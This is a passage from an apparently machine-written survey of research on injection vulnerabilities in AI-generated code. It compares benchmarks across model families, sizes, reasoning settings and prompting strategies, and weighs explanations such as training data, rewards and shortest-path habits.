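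A model that completes an isolated function may also lack information about where the data came from. Veracode varied the names of functions and variables so that they would not make the answer obvious, and it accepts that a model may be unable to identify which variables hold user text. When an agent has just written the comment form, its context shows that comments come from visitors. Peng and colleagues tried to avoid this ambiguity in CWEval by requiring each task to make the security-sensitive operation clear, for instance by stating that a value comes from a user. This may be one reason OpenAI's flagship could reach a perfect result on CWEval.

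Scanner errors and missing context do not explain all the failures, however. Santos de Moura and colleagues ran the programs and found that Qwen's code did put unescaped text into the page. Whether a model's habits cause a bug depends heavily on what the surrounding framework does with the text.

Frameworks do not prevent every case either. Gnuboard7 uses React and Laravel, a PHP framework that also escapes text by default, but it had 32 findings in the category that includes cross-site scripting. Xint does not explain them individually. One plausible reason is that a content management system has to publish posts with headings, links and bold text. To display this formatting, the program must turn off the framework's escaping for the post's HTML and use its own code to filter out dangerous instructions.

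## Why do models get some of these cases right and others wrong?

A model that prevents SQL injection by passing a surname to the database as a parameter will usually still allow log injection by writing a message to a log with its line breaks intact. Researchers have proposed four explanations. Models may copy insecure code from their training data. Their training may reward code that works, whether or not it is safe. They may be unable to follow data through a program. Or they may take the shortest solution that the language or the prompt offers. The last explanation fits most of the evidence, but it can't explain why two models behave differently on the same task.

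### Insecure examples in the training data

Models pass most of Veracode's SQL tasks, which makes SQL a poor example for Veracode's claim that a model "learns from frequency, not correctness". Veracode argues that models learn from public code, much of it old, in which queries built by joining strings far outnumber parameterised ones. If so, models have mostly learned to avoid the more common form, but Veracode gives no count of either kind.

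Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) showed in *Quality In, Quality Out* that training data affects the code models write. They ran the analyser Semgrep on 4.4 million Python functions from public projects, and it flagged 4.98% of them for faults ranging from security holes to useless code. They then fine-tuned one copy of a small DeepSeek model on the whole collection, and another on the collection without the flagged functions or those with syntax errors. They had each model write the same 551,641 functions. Semgrep flagged 5.85% of the first model's functions and 2.16% of the second's. The two models solved about the same share of a separate set of programming problems, 51% and 50%.

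Most of those faults had nothing to do with security. Improta and colleagues' breakdown implies that security issues fell by 45%, from about 5,000 to 2,800, while all other issues fell by 71%. Even the 45% may overstate the improvement, because the study used Semgrep both to clean the training data and to grade the results. The second model may have learned to avoid the patterns Semgrep recognises but not the bugs Semgrep misses. On the other hand, both models had already learned from a much larger body of code that nobody had cleaned for this test, which could explain some of the remaining issues.

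*Taught by the Flawed* (Xia and Alalfi, 2025) describes a much smaller experiment of the same kind, in which one of the five tasks was to write a database query. The model trained on unfiltered code pasted the username into the SQL, while the model trained on filtered code used placeholders. However, the filtered model's query repeated the condition on the username many times and needed repair before it would run. The models mostly failed at the other four tasks, and Xia and Alalfi call their evidence weak.

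These experiments support the claim that insecure examples make insecure output more likely, but they don't show that such examples explain why models handle SQL and logs differently. Showing that would require counting how often the training data contains the safe and unsafe forms of each, which neither study did.

### Rewards for code that works

Veracode also blames the way companies train and evaluate models. Developers want working code quickly, and unit tests measure whether code works. Safe and unsafe programs usually pass the same unit tests, so rewarding a model for passing them does little to teach it to write the safe version.

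This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, since none of the studies discussed here trained models with different rewards and compared their injection bugs. It also doesn't explain why models avoid queries built by joining strings but not raw log messages, since ordinary tests are about as likely to miss either one. One possible reason is that a joined query eventually fails on an ordinary name like O'Brien, while a log message with a line break never causes an error, so a model could learn from tests to handle apostrophes but not line breaks. This is speculation, and it fits web pages badly, because some models have learned to escape text there even though unescaped text seldom causes an error.

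The effects of training data and rewards are hard to separate after the fact. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review of research on the quality of generated code, lists the model's design, its training methods, the prompt and the surrounding software as further influences. An insecure program therefore doesn't prove that the model was trained on insecure examples.

### Log injection and the difficulty of tracing data

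Veracode's third explanation is that some flaws are harder to prevent than others. A model can tell from a single line that a SQL query is built by joining strings, but to prevent cross-site scripting or log injection it may have to follow a piece of text through several functions and files to a page or a log. Veracode argues that current models are not built for this kind of analysis.

Difficulty tracing where data came from is a poor explanation for failures in a single short function, though it may be a real problem in a large application. To prevent log injection, for example, the model only has to remove or replace the line breaks in a message. This is harmless for any message, so the model doesn't need to know where the message came from. Santos de Moura and colleagues conclude that the failures do not reflect a limit of capability, since GPT-5 often made the same kind of fix for HTTP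 headers.

SQL also requires a model to tell data from instructions, because the model has to identify which parts of a query are values in order to parameterise it. If models could not do this, they would fail at SQL as well.

Noticing that a line break matters could still be harder than removing it. *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) provides some evidence that models often write flaws they can identify. Five models were asked to review the security of 89 flawed programs, each model reviewing the ones it had written. They identified 70 of the 89 as vulnerable. Because the test included no safe programs, it doesn't show how often the models would flag one by mistake. Most of the flaws were errors in arithmetic and memory handling, so the result may not apply to injection.

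Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, looked for this knowledge inside models. They gave models pairs of safe and unsafe programs and recorded their activations, the numbers that a model computes as it processes text. From the average difference between the activations for safe and unsafe programs, they calculated a direction that represented secure code. While a model wrote insecure code, its activations tended to point the other way. The researchers also had a model complete a program for recording share orders, and it used placeholders in its SQL when they shifted its activations towards secure code but built the query by joining strings when they shifted them the opposite way.

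Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, tested a similar intervention on more tasks. They applied one adjustment for security and another for correctness to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model while it wrote code. Across 51 tasks, the share of programs in which CodeQL found cross-site scripting fell from 54.9% to 3.9%, but the share judged correct also fell, from 90.2% to 82.3%. They did not retrain the model, so it must already have been able to write most of the safe versions. These results are a best case because they chose the best settings on the same tasks that they reported. The method worked less well for code injection, where the rate fell only from 51.0% to 37.2%.

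Yan and Yao also found a possible reason why such knowledge goes unused. They used the model's activations to classify programs as safe or unsafe, with 71% to 87% accuracy. But the parts of the model that best indicated safety differed from those that most affected whether it wrote safe code. A model may therefore represent a flaw internally without this affecting the code it writes. Both studies used small, older models, and Yan and Yao did not test log injection, so this is only a possible explanation for why models leave the line breaks in.

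### Model code and Stack Overflow answers

People also write injection bugs, so comparing their code with models' code shows which faults are peculiar to models. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns* (Rashidi, July 2026) compares code from nine open-weight models with programmers' answers on Stack Overflow. It covers 31 programming tasks and 528 samples, 411 from models and 117 from people. The prompts did not ask for secure code. Rashidi scored the samples with pattern detectors, a simple form of static analysis that searches a program's text for signs of safe or unsafe practices.

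The detectors give models an advantage in SQL and web pages but not in shell commands:

| Pattern in the code | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Joins strings into SQL | 0% of 52 | 12% of 16 |
| Uses a template that escapes web text | 100% of 12 | 0% of 4 |
| Uses the risky shell form | 42% of 12 | 14% of 7 |

The risky shell form is Python's `shell=True`, an option that passes a command to a shell instead of starting the program directly. According to Rashidi, models use it because it is "the shortest complete solution" to the request. Rashidi finds that models do well when the safe choice is a well-known library feature, and badly when the programmer has to anticipate a danger that the prompt doesn't mention. The models' repairs of flawed programs in the same study showed a similar pattern.

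The shell samples are too few to support a strong conclusion. Five of the 12 model samples used the risky form, compared with one of the seven human samples. If models and people used it equally often, a difference at least this large in the same direction would occur about a quarter of the time. The SQL figure for people is also fragile because it represents two answers.

Text matching adds further doubt because a match on `shell=True` doesn't show whether the program has already quoted the file name correctly. The detectors also found an argument vector, which is the safe form, in only two of the 12 model samples for the shell task, so at least five samples matched neither the safe nor the risky pattern. The model answer that Rashidi prints as an example uses an argument vector.

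The human answers don't fairly represent what programmers would write today. Many are old, and Stack Overflow answers often solve one narrow problem and leave the rest to the reader. The human answers average 14 lines of code, and the model samples average 50. A longer program has more places for a mistake, but it is also more likely to contain a protection that a detector can find.

These lengths also show that "shortest" cannot mean the fewest characters. Models write long programs with comments and error handling, but they leave out a step that the requested feature can work without.

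Models do unusually badly on Java in Veracode's tests, and Veracode suspects that they learned too much from old Java code. One of Rashidi's SQL tasks asked for a database query in Spring, a popular Java framework. All 12 model samples used Spring's built-in database tools, and none built the query by joining strings. Twelve samples are too few to refute Veracode's explanation, but they suggest that the library matters as well as the language.

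### The same task in different languages

Santos de Moura and colleagues provide what amount to natural experiments, because CWEval sets similar tasks in several languages whose libraries have different defaults. The clearest contrast concerns YAML, a text format that programs often use for settings. Some YAML loaders can follow instructions in a file to create objects or run code, so text meant as data can take control of the program. In Python, the choice looks like this:

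```python
settings = yaml.load(text, Loader=Loader)   # unsafe loader
settings = yaml.safe_load(text)            # safe loader
```

CWEval's Python prompt imports the unsafe YAML loader, and 80% of the working Python programs were insecure. About one in five of the programs that the researchers inspected called `safe_load` instead, and all of those were secure. All of the working JavaScript programs were secure because their YAML loader is safe by default.

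The models used what was in the prompt. They were not minimising length here, because the safe Python line is shorter than the unsafe one.

A JavaScript program that used the default loader could not fail, so we can infer little from the JavaScript result about how careful the models were. The result does show that using the default loader can be harmless with one library and dangerous with another. On the calculator tasks, where only Python has a ready-made parser, the models did better in Python than in JavaScript, so they are not more careful in JavaScript in general.

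Verifying signed login tokens gives a similar result, although a mistake there isn't an injection bug. A program that verifies such a token should accept only the signing algorithm it expects. The Python library won't decode a token unless the programmer names an algorithm, and only 4% of working Python programs were insecure. The rate was 73% in Go and 71% in C, where the insecure programs accepted any algorithm of the right general type.

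Across all the models, escaping for web pages was least common in C, the language without a ready-made escaping function. The typical insecure C program appended the user's name to the page with `strcat(message, username)`. This fits a preference for the shortest solution, but it fits the difficulty explanation equally well, because writing an escaping function in C takes more skill than calling an existing one.

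Unpacking an archive is a better test of the two explanations. An archive can contain a file name such as `../notes.txt`, where the two dots mean the parent folder. A program that doesn't check the path may write that file outside the intended folder. The C and C++ prompts include an example of extraction without this check, and the models reproduced it. In Python, they called the library's `extractall` function without a filter. Go had neither an example in the prompt nor a ready-made function, and the models mostly wrote their own check. If difficulty were the main obstacle, the models should have done worse in Go, because they had to do more of the work themselves.

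### Where the shortest path falls short

The differences between languages fit the shortest-path explanation well, but training data could also explain them. Python and JavaScript differ both in their libraries and in the public code that models learn from. The Python code in the training data may contain many calls to the unsafe YAML loader, so a model might choose that loader even if nothing in the prompt favored it. A direct test would keep the Python task and change only the import, but Santos de Moura and colleagues left CWEval's prompts unaltered so that their results would be comparable with earlier work. Some of the differences also rest on only one or two tasks.

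Broad rankings of languages are even less reliable. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) reports more weaknesses in JavaScript and Java than in Python and Go. In the 32-model study, Go had the second-highest rate of insecure code, after C, and JavaScript had a lower rate. The two studies used different tasks, so a language's place in a ranking may reflect the libraries and examples that came with those tasks.

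The amount of extra code that safety requires can explain much of the difference between SQL and logs. Drivers for SQL databases accept parameters in the same call that runs the query, so the safe version takes almost no extra code. Making a log message safe takes an extra step, and the program works without it. But escaping text for a web page in Python also takes an extra step, and several new models do it, while almost none remove line breaks from log messages. Cross-site scripting, which escaping prevents, is much better known than log injection and ranks first in MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. Models have therefore probably seen many more warnings about it in their training data, although none of these studies counted them.

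Differences between models also suggest that training matters. OpenAI's and Qwen's newest flagships were at opposite extremes in escaping web text, even though both received the same prompts, in the same languages and with the same libraries. The difference must therefore come from the models themselves, most likely from how their developers trained them. The study cannot show whether the examples, the rewards or some other part of training was responsible.

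## Do newer models, larger models and more reasoning make fewer injection bugs?

Newer models generally write safer code than older ones from the same developer, but some new versions bring back bugs that their predecessors avoided. A model's size matters less than its release date. More reasoning can greatly improve a model's quoting when the model can identify which parsers will read its command, although not every model benefits.

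### An early warning about capable models

In 2023, better coding models seemed to write less secure code. For *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023) used 189 static analysis rules to find insecure lines in open-source projects. They gave models either the ten lines before an insecure one or a description of the code, and checked whether the answers contained an insecure practice. Seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families wrote insecure code 30% of the time on average, and models with higher scores for code quality tended to do so more often.

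That result comes partly from how Bhatt and colleagues measured quality. They scored each answer by its similarity to the original code, which contained the insecure line, so a model that reproduced the line gained on quality and failed on security. The test also didn't run the code, so a useless answer could pass. And the model that the paper describes as the most capable coder passed 75% of the tests, above the 70% average.

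Later studies that run the generated code find that more capable versions of a model usually write more secure code. Bhatt and colleagues had suspected that stronger models learn insecure coding patterns more faithfully from their training data, which may have been true of those seven models.

### Veracode's average

Veracode's tests appeared to show no progress for a year. The average pass rate was 55% in July 2025, about 55% in spring 2026 and 56% in July 2026, when *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026) described it as stuck.

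The average has since changed to 62%, according to a Veracode (2026) press release of 29 October, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol sharing first place at 73%. The new average covers 18 models, compared with 11 in July, so part of the change may come from which models Veracode tested.

The design of the test helps to explain why the average stayed flat for so long. It gives equal weight to SQL injection, weak cryptography, cross-site scripting and log injection, and models pass only about 14% of the tasks on the last two. Suppose a model matched those low averages but made no mistakes at all on SQL and cryptography. Its score would be:

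```text
(100 + 100 + 15.4 + 12.4) / 4 = 56.9
```

A model can therefore score above 57% only if it beats the average on cross-site scripting or log injection. A model that passed 85% of the easier tasks and 14% of the harder ones would score just under 50%. In Veracode's results from October 2025, six Claude versions from Sonnet 3.5 to Sonnet 4.5 all scored close to that, between 49% and 53%.

GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, both released in August 2025, scored 70% and 72% in the same results. Even if both were perfect on SQL and cryptography, GPT-5 must have passed at least 40% of the cross-site scripting and log injection tasks combined, and GPT-5 Mini at least 44%. That October, Veracode nevertheless reported improvement only on SQL injection. Its trend lines cover more than 100 models, so a large gain by two of them could easily go unnoticed.

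The same calculation gives a minimum of 46% for the two leading models in October 2026, and 24% for the average of all 18 models. The real figures are probably higher, because few models are perfect on the easier tasks.

Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, compares Veracode's July and October results for individual weaknesses. The pass rate rose from 83% to 83.7% for SQL injection and from 15% to 18% for cross-site scripting. The October figures probably include older models, as the July ones appeared to. If they covered only the 18 new models, the pass rate for log injection would have had to jump from 12% to 59% to produce an average of 62%. But if they include more than 100 older models, the three-point rise for cross-site scripting means the new models passed roughly a third or more of those tasks.

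The best score has hardly changed in a year, rising from GPT-5 Mini's 72% to 73%. If the test still has 80 tasks, that difference is less than one task. Veracode's press release calls 73% a record but gives the previous high as 68%, not 72%. The larger change is that Anthropic has caught up, since its Claude Opus 4.1 scored only 49% in 2025.

OpenAI's models improved unevenly. According to Veracode's spring update, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did no better than GPT-4.1, which had scored 59%, but GPT-5.5 reached 68%.

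### The same model families over time

Santos de Moura and colleagues compare each developer's models with its own earlier ones, which shows progress more clearly. In all seven families, the newest flagship wrote more code that both worked and was secure than the first flagship did, but none closed the functionality-security gap. With one attempt per task, the gap for the newest flagships ranged from 13 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

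This table shows how many percentage points each family's gap has changed since its first flagship in the study. A negative number means the gap narrowed.

| Family | First and newest flagship | Change by middle version | Change by newest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o (May 2024), GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | -20.5 | -17.5 |
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024), V4 Pro (April 2026) | -1.1 | -9.4 |
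| MiniMax | M2.1 (December 2025), M3 (June 2026) | +1.0 | -5.6 |
| Qwen | Qwen 3 (April 2025), Qwen 3.5 (February 2026) | +0.5 | -5.0 |
| Z.ai | GLM 4.5 (July 2025), GLM 5.2 (June 2026) | -1.4 | -4.6 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 (November 2025), Kimi K2.7 (June 2026) | +0.5 | -3.7 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro (February 2024), Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | -6.5 | -2.7 |

By the newest version, the changes are statistically significant for every family except Google's, whose gap narrowed significantly only when each task was attempted 50 times. The periods differ greatly in length, so the table doesn't show which developer improved fastest.

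About 45% of the working programs from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro were insecure, compared with about 30% of those from Gemini 3.1 Pro, so someone who keeps the newer model's code because it works is less likely to be keeping an insecure program. The small change in the gap between the share of programs that worked and the share that both worked and were secure hides this improvement. The gap hardly changed because both shares rose by similar amounts, the first from 69% to 94% and the second from roughly 38% to 66%.

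*Smarter, but Not Safer*, by Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues, reaches a gloomier conclusion from the same benchmark. They tested four successive versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama, with ten programs per task. With ten attempts, the gap was 10 points for GPT-5.2, 17.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 25.2 for Llama 4 Scout, the newest version of each. These figures are not comparable with the one-attempt gaps above.

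Cannavale and colleagues call the improvement in GPT and Claude marginal, at about five points, but that figure covers only the first step, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o and from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 3.7. Using a statistical model, they estimate that the gap had narrowed by 21.6 points for GPT and 12.9 for Claude by the newest versions. Only Llama showed no significant change, so the paper's title fits Llama well but GPT and Claude badly.

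All five open-weight families in the 32-model study narrowed their gaps, which contradicts the impression from the other study that open models were not improving. That impression came from Llama alone, the only family in that study with downloadable weights.

The benchmark also covers weaknesses other than injection, so a narrower gap doesn't necessarily mean fewer injection bugs. Cannavale and colleagues' results for individual injection bugs are mixed. All of GPT-4 Turbo's working programs failed the test for cross-site scripting, while none of GPT-4.1's did. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 differed in the same way. But every Claude version failed on XPath injection, and all 12 models nearly always failed on log injection and response splitting.

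Claude's improvement on cross-site scripting hardly appears in Veracode's overall results, where Sonnet 3.7 scored 51% and Sonnet 4 scored 53%. Cross-site scripting makes up a quarter of Veracode's tasks, so a complete fix should have added about 20 points. The missing context in Veracode's prompts may explain the small gain, if Sonnet 4 learned to escape text that clearly comes from a user but not text of unknown origin.

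Li and colleagues tested two pairs of successive model versions on one-off commands at default settings. Claude Opus 5 passed 18 more tasks than Opus 4.8 when a warning described the second parser, but only three more with a single shell. GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.5 differed by no more than three tasks in either case, and GPT-5.5 was ahead with a single shell. A newer model has little room to improve where the older one already makes few quoting mistakes.

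Only Veracode tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, the newest models in any of these tests. QuoteBench's main results date from July 2026, and the newest model in the 32-model study came out in August. Developers' announcements may not fill this gap. Cannavale and colleagues found that the announcements for GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 emphasised whether code works and included no systematic test of whether it is secure.

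### Bugs that return in newer versions

A model can improve on average and still lose a protection its predecessor had. As described earlier, `eval` returned in Gemini 3.1 Pro's calculators, and OpenAI's newest models lost some of GPT-5's progress on response splitting.

The compact GPT-5.6 Luna wrote less secure code than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 weaknesses that Santos de Moura and colleagues examined closely. The difference was large on at least four of them.

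Unsafe loading of data, the fault behind the YAML example in the previous section, has also returned. Almost every working program from DeepSeek's newest models had this fault. Cannavale and colleagues found it in 53% of GPT-5.2's working programs, but in none from the three earlier GPT versions.

One regression has an identifiable cause. In a task that involves searching text, earlier flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek looked for the exact characters they received. The newest flagships treat those characters as a regular expression, a small language for describing patterns. In Python, the difference looks like this:

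```python
found = query in text                         # looks for the exact characters
found = re.search(query, text) is not None    # reads them as a pattern
```

The benchmark tests whether somebody can supply a pattern that takes an extremely long time to process, but ordinary text can also cause bugs when the code treats it as a regular expression. A dot stands for any character, so a search for "3.5" would also find "345". A search for "(draft" would raise an error because the parenthesis never closes. These are injection bugs if the user meant to search for plain text. The newer code is more flexible, which may be why models write it.

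Some setbacks were temporary. With 50 attempts per task, the middle versions of Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot had gaps 3.6 to 7.4 points wider than the first versions, which suggests that they no longer produced any secure solution to some tasks. All three families recovered in their newest versions. Qwen's middle version, Qwen 3 Coder, was a specialised programming model, but it was clearly the least secure Qwen flagship on six of the 16 weaknesses. Coding models also have no advantage in Veracode's series, where they average 51% and general models average 52%.

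Santos de Moura and colleagues do not know why models lose these protections. The benchmark has so few tasks for some weaknesses that a regression on it may not extend to similar code elsewhere. The researchers advise repeating security checks after every change of model.

### Larger and smaller models

Within a family, the larger model is often safer, but the difference is usually small. Santos de Moura and colleagues compared each of 11 flagship models with a compact model from the same stage of its family, once with one attempt per task and once with 50. Thirteen of these 22 comparisons showed no significant difference, and the compact model had the wider gap in eight of the other nine.

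Eight out of nine overstates the evidence, because some pairs of models are counted twice. The nine significant results come from seven pairs, and the compact model was less secure in six of those pairs. About one of the 22 comparisons would also be expected to look significant by chance.

The exception is Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose gap with one attempt was 4.8 points narrower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Flash came out six months after Pro, which may explain the difference. Google and OpenAI do not publish their models' sizes, so for those families the comparison is between a cheaper model and a more expensive one.

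Comparing open-weight models tests the effect of size more directly, but the results are inconsistent. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and V4 Flash has 284 billion. Their programs worked about equally often, but the smaller model's gap was 5.9 points wider. The two Qwen 3.5 models differ even more in relative size, with 397 billion and 27 billion parameters, yet their gaps were almost identical. DeepSeek's gap with 50 attempts also narrowed by 11.4 points from V3 to V3.2, although the model's size stayed the same.

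Veracode finds almost no effect of model size across its whole series. Models with more than 100 billion parameters average 53%, and both groups of smaller models average 51%. A real effect could be hard to see in these averages because they mix models of different ages from different developers, and most of the models have similar trouble with the same two weaknesses. Comparisons within model families give mixed results. The 120-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's gpt-oss scored 65% and the 20-billion-parameter version scored 57%, but GPT-5 Mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5, and the two sizes of Qwen3 Coder both scored 50%.

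*Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested six large models and two small ones on prompts that left out security requirements or conflicted with them. All eight wrote vulnerable code more than 56% of the time. The large models therefore did not reliably write safe code, although the study covers many weaknesses besides injection.

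Size makes a clearer difference when a command has to stay correct after passing through a second parser. At their best settings, with a warning about the parser, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 94.6% of QuoteBench's tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 64.3% and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 37.5%. These models also differ in version, so size may not explain the whole gap. Among three small Qwen3.5 models, the 27-billion-parameter model passed 17 of 56 tasks, the 9-billion model passed 10 and the 4-billion model passed 12.

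### More reasoning before the answer

Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer. In Veracode's series, they pass 56% of the tasks, compared with 51% for other models. The largest contrast is between GPT-5, which passes 70%, and GPT-5-chat, a version without reasoning, which passes 52%. Veracode suggests that reasoning works like an internal code review.

That comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because OpenAI may also have trained the two models differently. Veracode suggests that the training may have included security work, since OpenAI had tested GPT-5 on hacking exercises. In the one case Veracode reports where only the reasoning effort setting changed, o4 Mini scored 59% at both its normal and high settings.

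Models have also become safer without reasoning. Cannavale and colleagues turned reasoning off for GPT-5.2, and its gap with one attempt was 14.4 points, close to the 13 points for GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning. DeepSeek's flagships narrowed their gap by 9.4 points, although none of them reasoned before answering in the 32-model study. Reasoning also doesn't reliably remove the most persistent bugs. GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both failed almost every time on log injection, even with reasoning.

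QuoteBench gives the most detailed evidence on effort. Li and colleagues warned each model that a second parser would read its command, then varied the effort setting. The last column shows the average number of tokens per answer, including any reasoning tokens the developer reported.

| Model | Tasks passed at each setting, lowest first (%) | Tokens at lowest and highest setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 91.1, 92.9, 98.2, 98.2 | 362 and 1,073 |
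| GPT-5.5 | 94.6, 92.9, 91.1, 100.0 | 507 and 2,757 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.7, 91.1, 96.4, 100.0, 98.2 | 796 and 3,499 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 71.4, 75.0, 96.4, 92.9, 100.0 | 332 and 2,396 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3, 48.2, 50.0, 62.5, 94.6 | 835 and 6,960 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.2, 28.6, 64.3, 62.5 | 28 and 4,539 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.1, 91.1, 91.1 | 5,267 and 6,308 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.1, 58.9, 64.3, 62.5 | 3,851 and 3,389 |
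| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1, 37.5, 32.1, 26.8 | 5,432 and 4,783 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.6, 28.6 | 20 and 7,489 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.3, 14.3, 14.3, 14.3 | 20 and 20 |

Opus 4.8 improved most, from 22 tasks to 53, and more than half of that gain came at the final setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at 91.1%, while Haiku 4.5 rose slightly and then fell. Each score comes from a single reply per task, so a change of two or three tasks between settings may be chance, but Opus 4.8's gain is far too large to be explained that way.

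The token counts help explain the flat scores. Even at its lowest reasoning setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro used more than 5,000 tokens per answer, and the highest setting added only about 20%. Haiku 4.5 used slightly fewer tokens at its highest setting than at its lowest. Flash-Lite gave the same replies at all four settings. For these models, the setting barely changed the amount of reasoning, so their results are weak evidence about whether more reasoning would help.

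Seven models used at least roughly three times as many tokens at their highest reasoning setting as at their lowest, and six of them passed more tasks at the highest setting. The seventh, Qwen3.5-27B, went from 20 tokens to almost 7,500 but passed the same number of tasks. Extra reasoning evidently helps only if the model can work out the quoting rules.

Models that use more tokens don't necessarily pass more tasks than other models, either. GPT-5.6-sol passed 98.2% of the tasks using an average of 773 tokens, while Opus 4.8 passed 94.6% using nearly 7,000.

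Default effort settings complicate comparisons between models. Without an explicit effort setting, Opus 4.8 performed about as well as at its second-highest setting, and Opus 5 about as well as at medium. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.4% by default, lower than at any of its three explicit settings. In that run, Li and colleagues limited its answers to 4,096 tokens, fewer than it used on average in the effort test. The limit may have cut off some of its reasoning and made it look weaker in the main comparison.

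With a single shell, most of these models are already so accurate that more reasoning can add little, though Opus 4.8 improved from 87.5% at its lowest reasoning setting to 98.2% at its highest. But if the harness adds a second parser without telling the model, more reasoning hardly helps. Six models' success rates then stayed between 23.2% and 33.9%, and none varied by more than 5.4 points across its reasoning settings.

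## How much do instructions, self-review and training help?

Instructions that name a specific danger can prevent many injection bugs, while a general request for secure code does little and sometimes seems to make the code less secure. Models can usually repair a flaw once told about it, although some repairs remove the unsafe code without making the program safe. Training can change a model's behavior more thoroughly, depending on what the training rewards.

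### Advice about escaping

QuoteBench provides the most direct test of instructions. In the experiments with a second parser, the warning told a model that its reply would go inside double quotation marks but not what to do about it. Li and colleagues then compared this warning with one that also gave advice on escaping. Each model answered the 56 tasks once under each version. They collected both sets of replies in the same period, so a change in a provider's service is unlikely to explain the differences.

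| Model | Passed with warning only | Passed with warning and advice | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 | 8 | +1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17 | 18 | +1.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 32 | +12.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30 | 34 | +7.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32 | 46 | +25.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49 | 53 | +7.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52 | 54 | +3.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 54 | 49 | -8.9 |

The advice raised the average success rate from 59.4% to 65.6%, and Sonnet 4.6 accounts for half of that gain. Li and colleagues conclude that the warning is enough for the strongest models and that the weakest can't use either version. Advice helps most for the models in between, which can follow an escaping rule but don't reliably work it out themselves.

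Whether advice or extra reasoning works better depends on the model. Sonnet 4.6 passed 46 tasks with advice and 36 without it at its best reasoning setting, while Opus 4.8 passed 34 with advice and 53 at its highest reasoning setting.

GPT-5.6-sol's drop of five tasks may be partly chance. With the same warning and no advice, it passed 51 tasks in the main comparison and 54 here, so its score can vary by three tasks under the same instruction. The advice may also have led it to add backslashes to text it had already escaped.

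The paper does not give the wording of the advice. The models failed 154 of 448 tasks even with the advice, so it is still better to have the harness do the escaping where possible.

### General requests for secure code

Evidence on lasting programs is less direct, because most tests of security instructions combine injection with other weaknesses. Blain and Noiseux gave five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 50 programming tasks with and without a security prompt. The prompt asked for good security practice, protection against integer overflow (a number growing too large for the space reserved for it) and production-ready code. Their analyser found flaws in 162 of 250 programs (64.8%) without the prompt and 152 (60.8%) with it. With the prompt, Mistral Large wrote six fewer flawed programs and Llama 3.3 wrote one more.

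Blain and Noiseux's conclusion that insecure habits are too ingrained for instructions to change is too strong for injection. The only specific danger they mention in describing the prompt is integer overflow. Only one of their five task categories covers SQL queries, file paths and shell commands, and they do not report how the prompt affected it. They also founded the company that makes the analyser, and they do not describe testing whether the programs worked.

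Flood tested nine models with six levels of prompting. The lowest level does not mention security, and the next adds "write secure code". Higher levels name the kind of threat, explain security principles, and show examples of safe and unsafe code. The highest asks the model to review and fix its own output. The table shows security scores, as percentages, at four of the levels.

| Model | No mention of security | "Write secure code" | Code examples | Self-review |
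|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 61.5 | 58.2 | 59.5 | 60.5 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 60.3 | 53.9 | 56.0 | 53.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 57.0 | 51.8 | 56.3 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4o | 56.8 | 55.0 | 59.0 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3 | 51.0 | 56.8 | 53.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.9 | 61.7 | 61.8 | 61.4 |
| Qwen 3 Coder 30B | 55.6 | 54.6 | 58.6 | 56.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.3 | 59.1 | 59.8 | 61.9 |
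| GPT-4o Mini | 54.1 | 51.1 | 59.0 | 54.2 |

Simply asking for secure code lowered the score of every model except the two Claude models. Flood's summary reports gains of 5.4 to 6.8 points for Anthropic's models and losses for four of the five models that ran locally. Those figures roughly match the self-review column. With code examples, only three of the five local models scored lower, and GPT-4o Mini gained almost as much as the Claude models.

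Flood suggests that different providers' models process instructions differently. The scoring may also explain some of the losses, because a model that responds to the request by adding a login check or encryption gives the detectors more code to flag. Some of the smaller changes may be chance. In Flood's repeated runs at a high randomness setting, a model's best and worst scores differed by 6.65 points on average.

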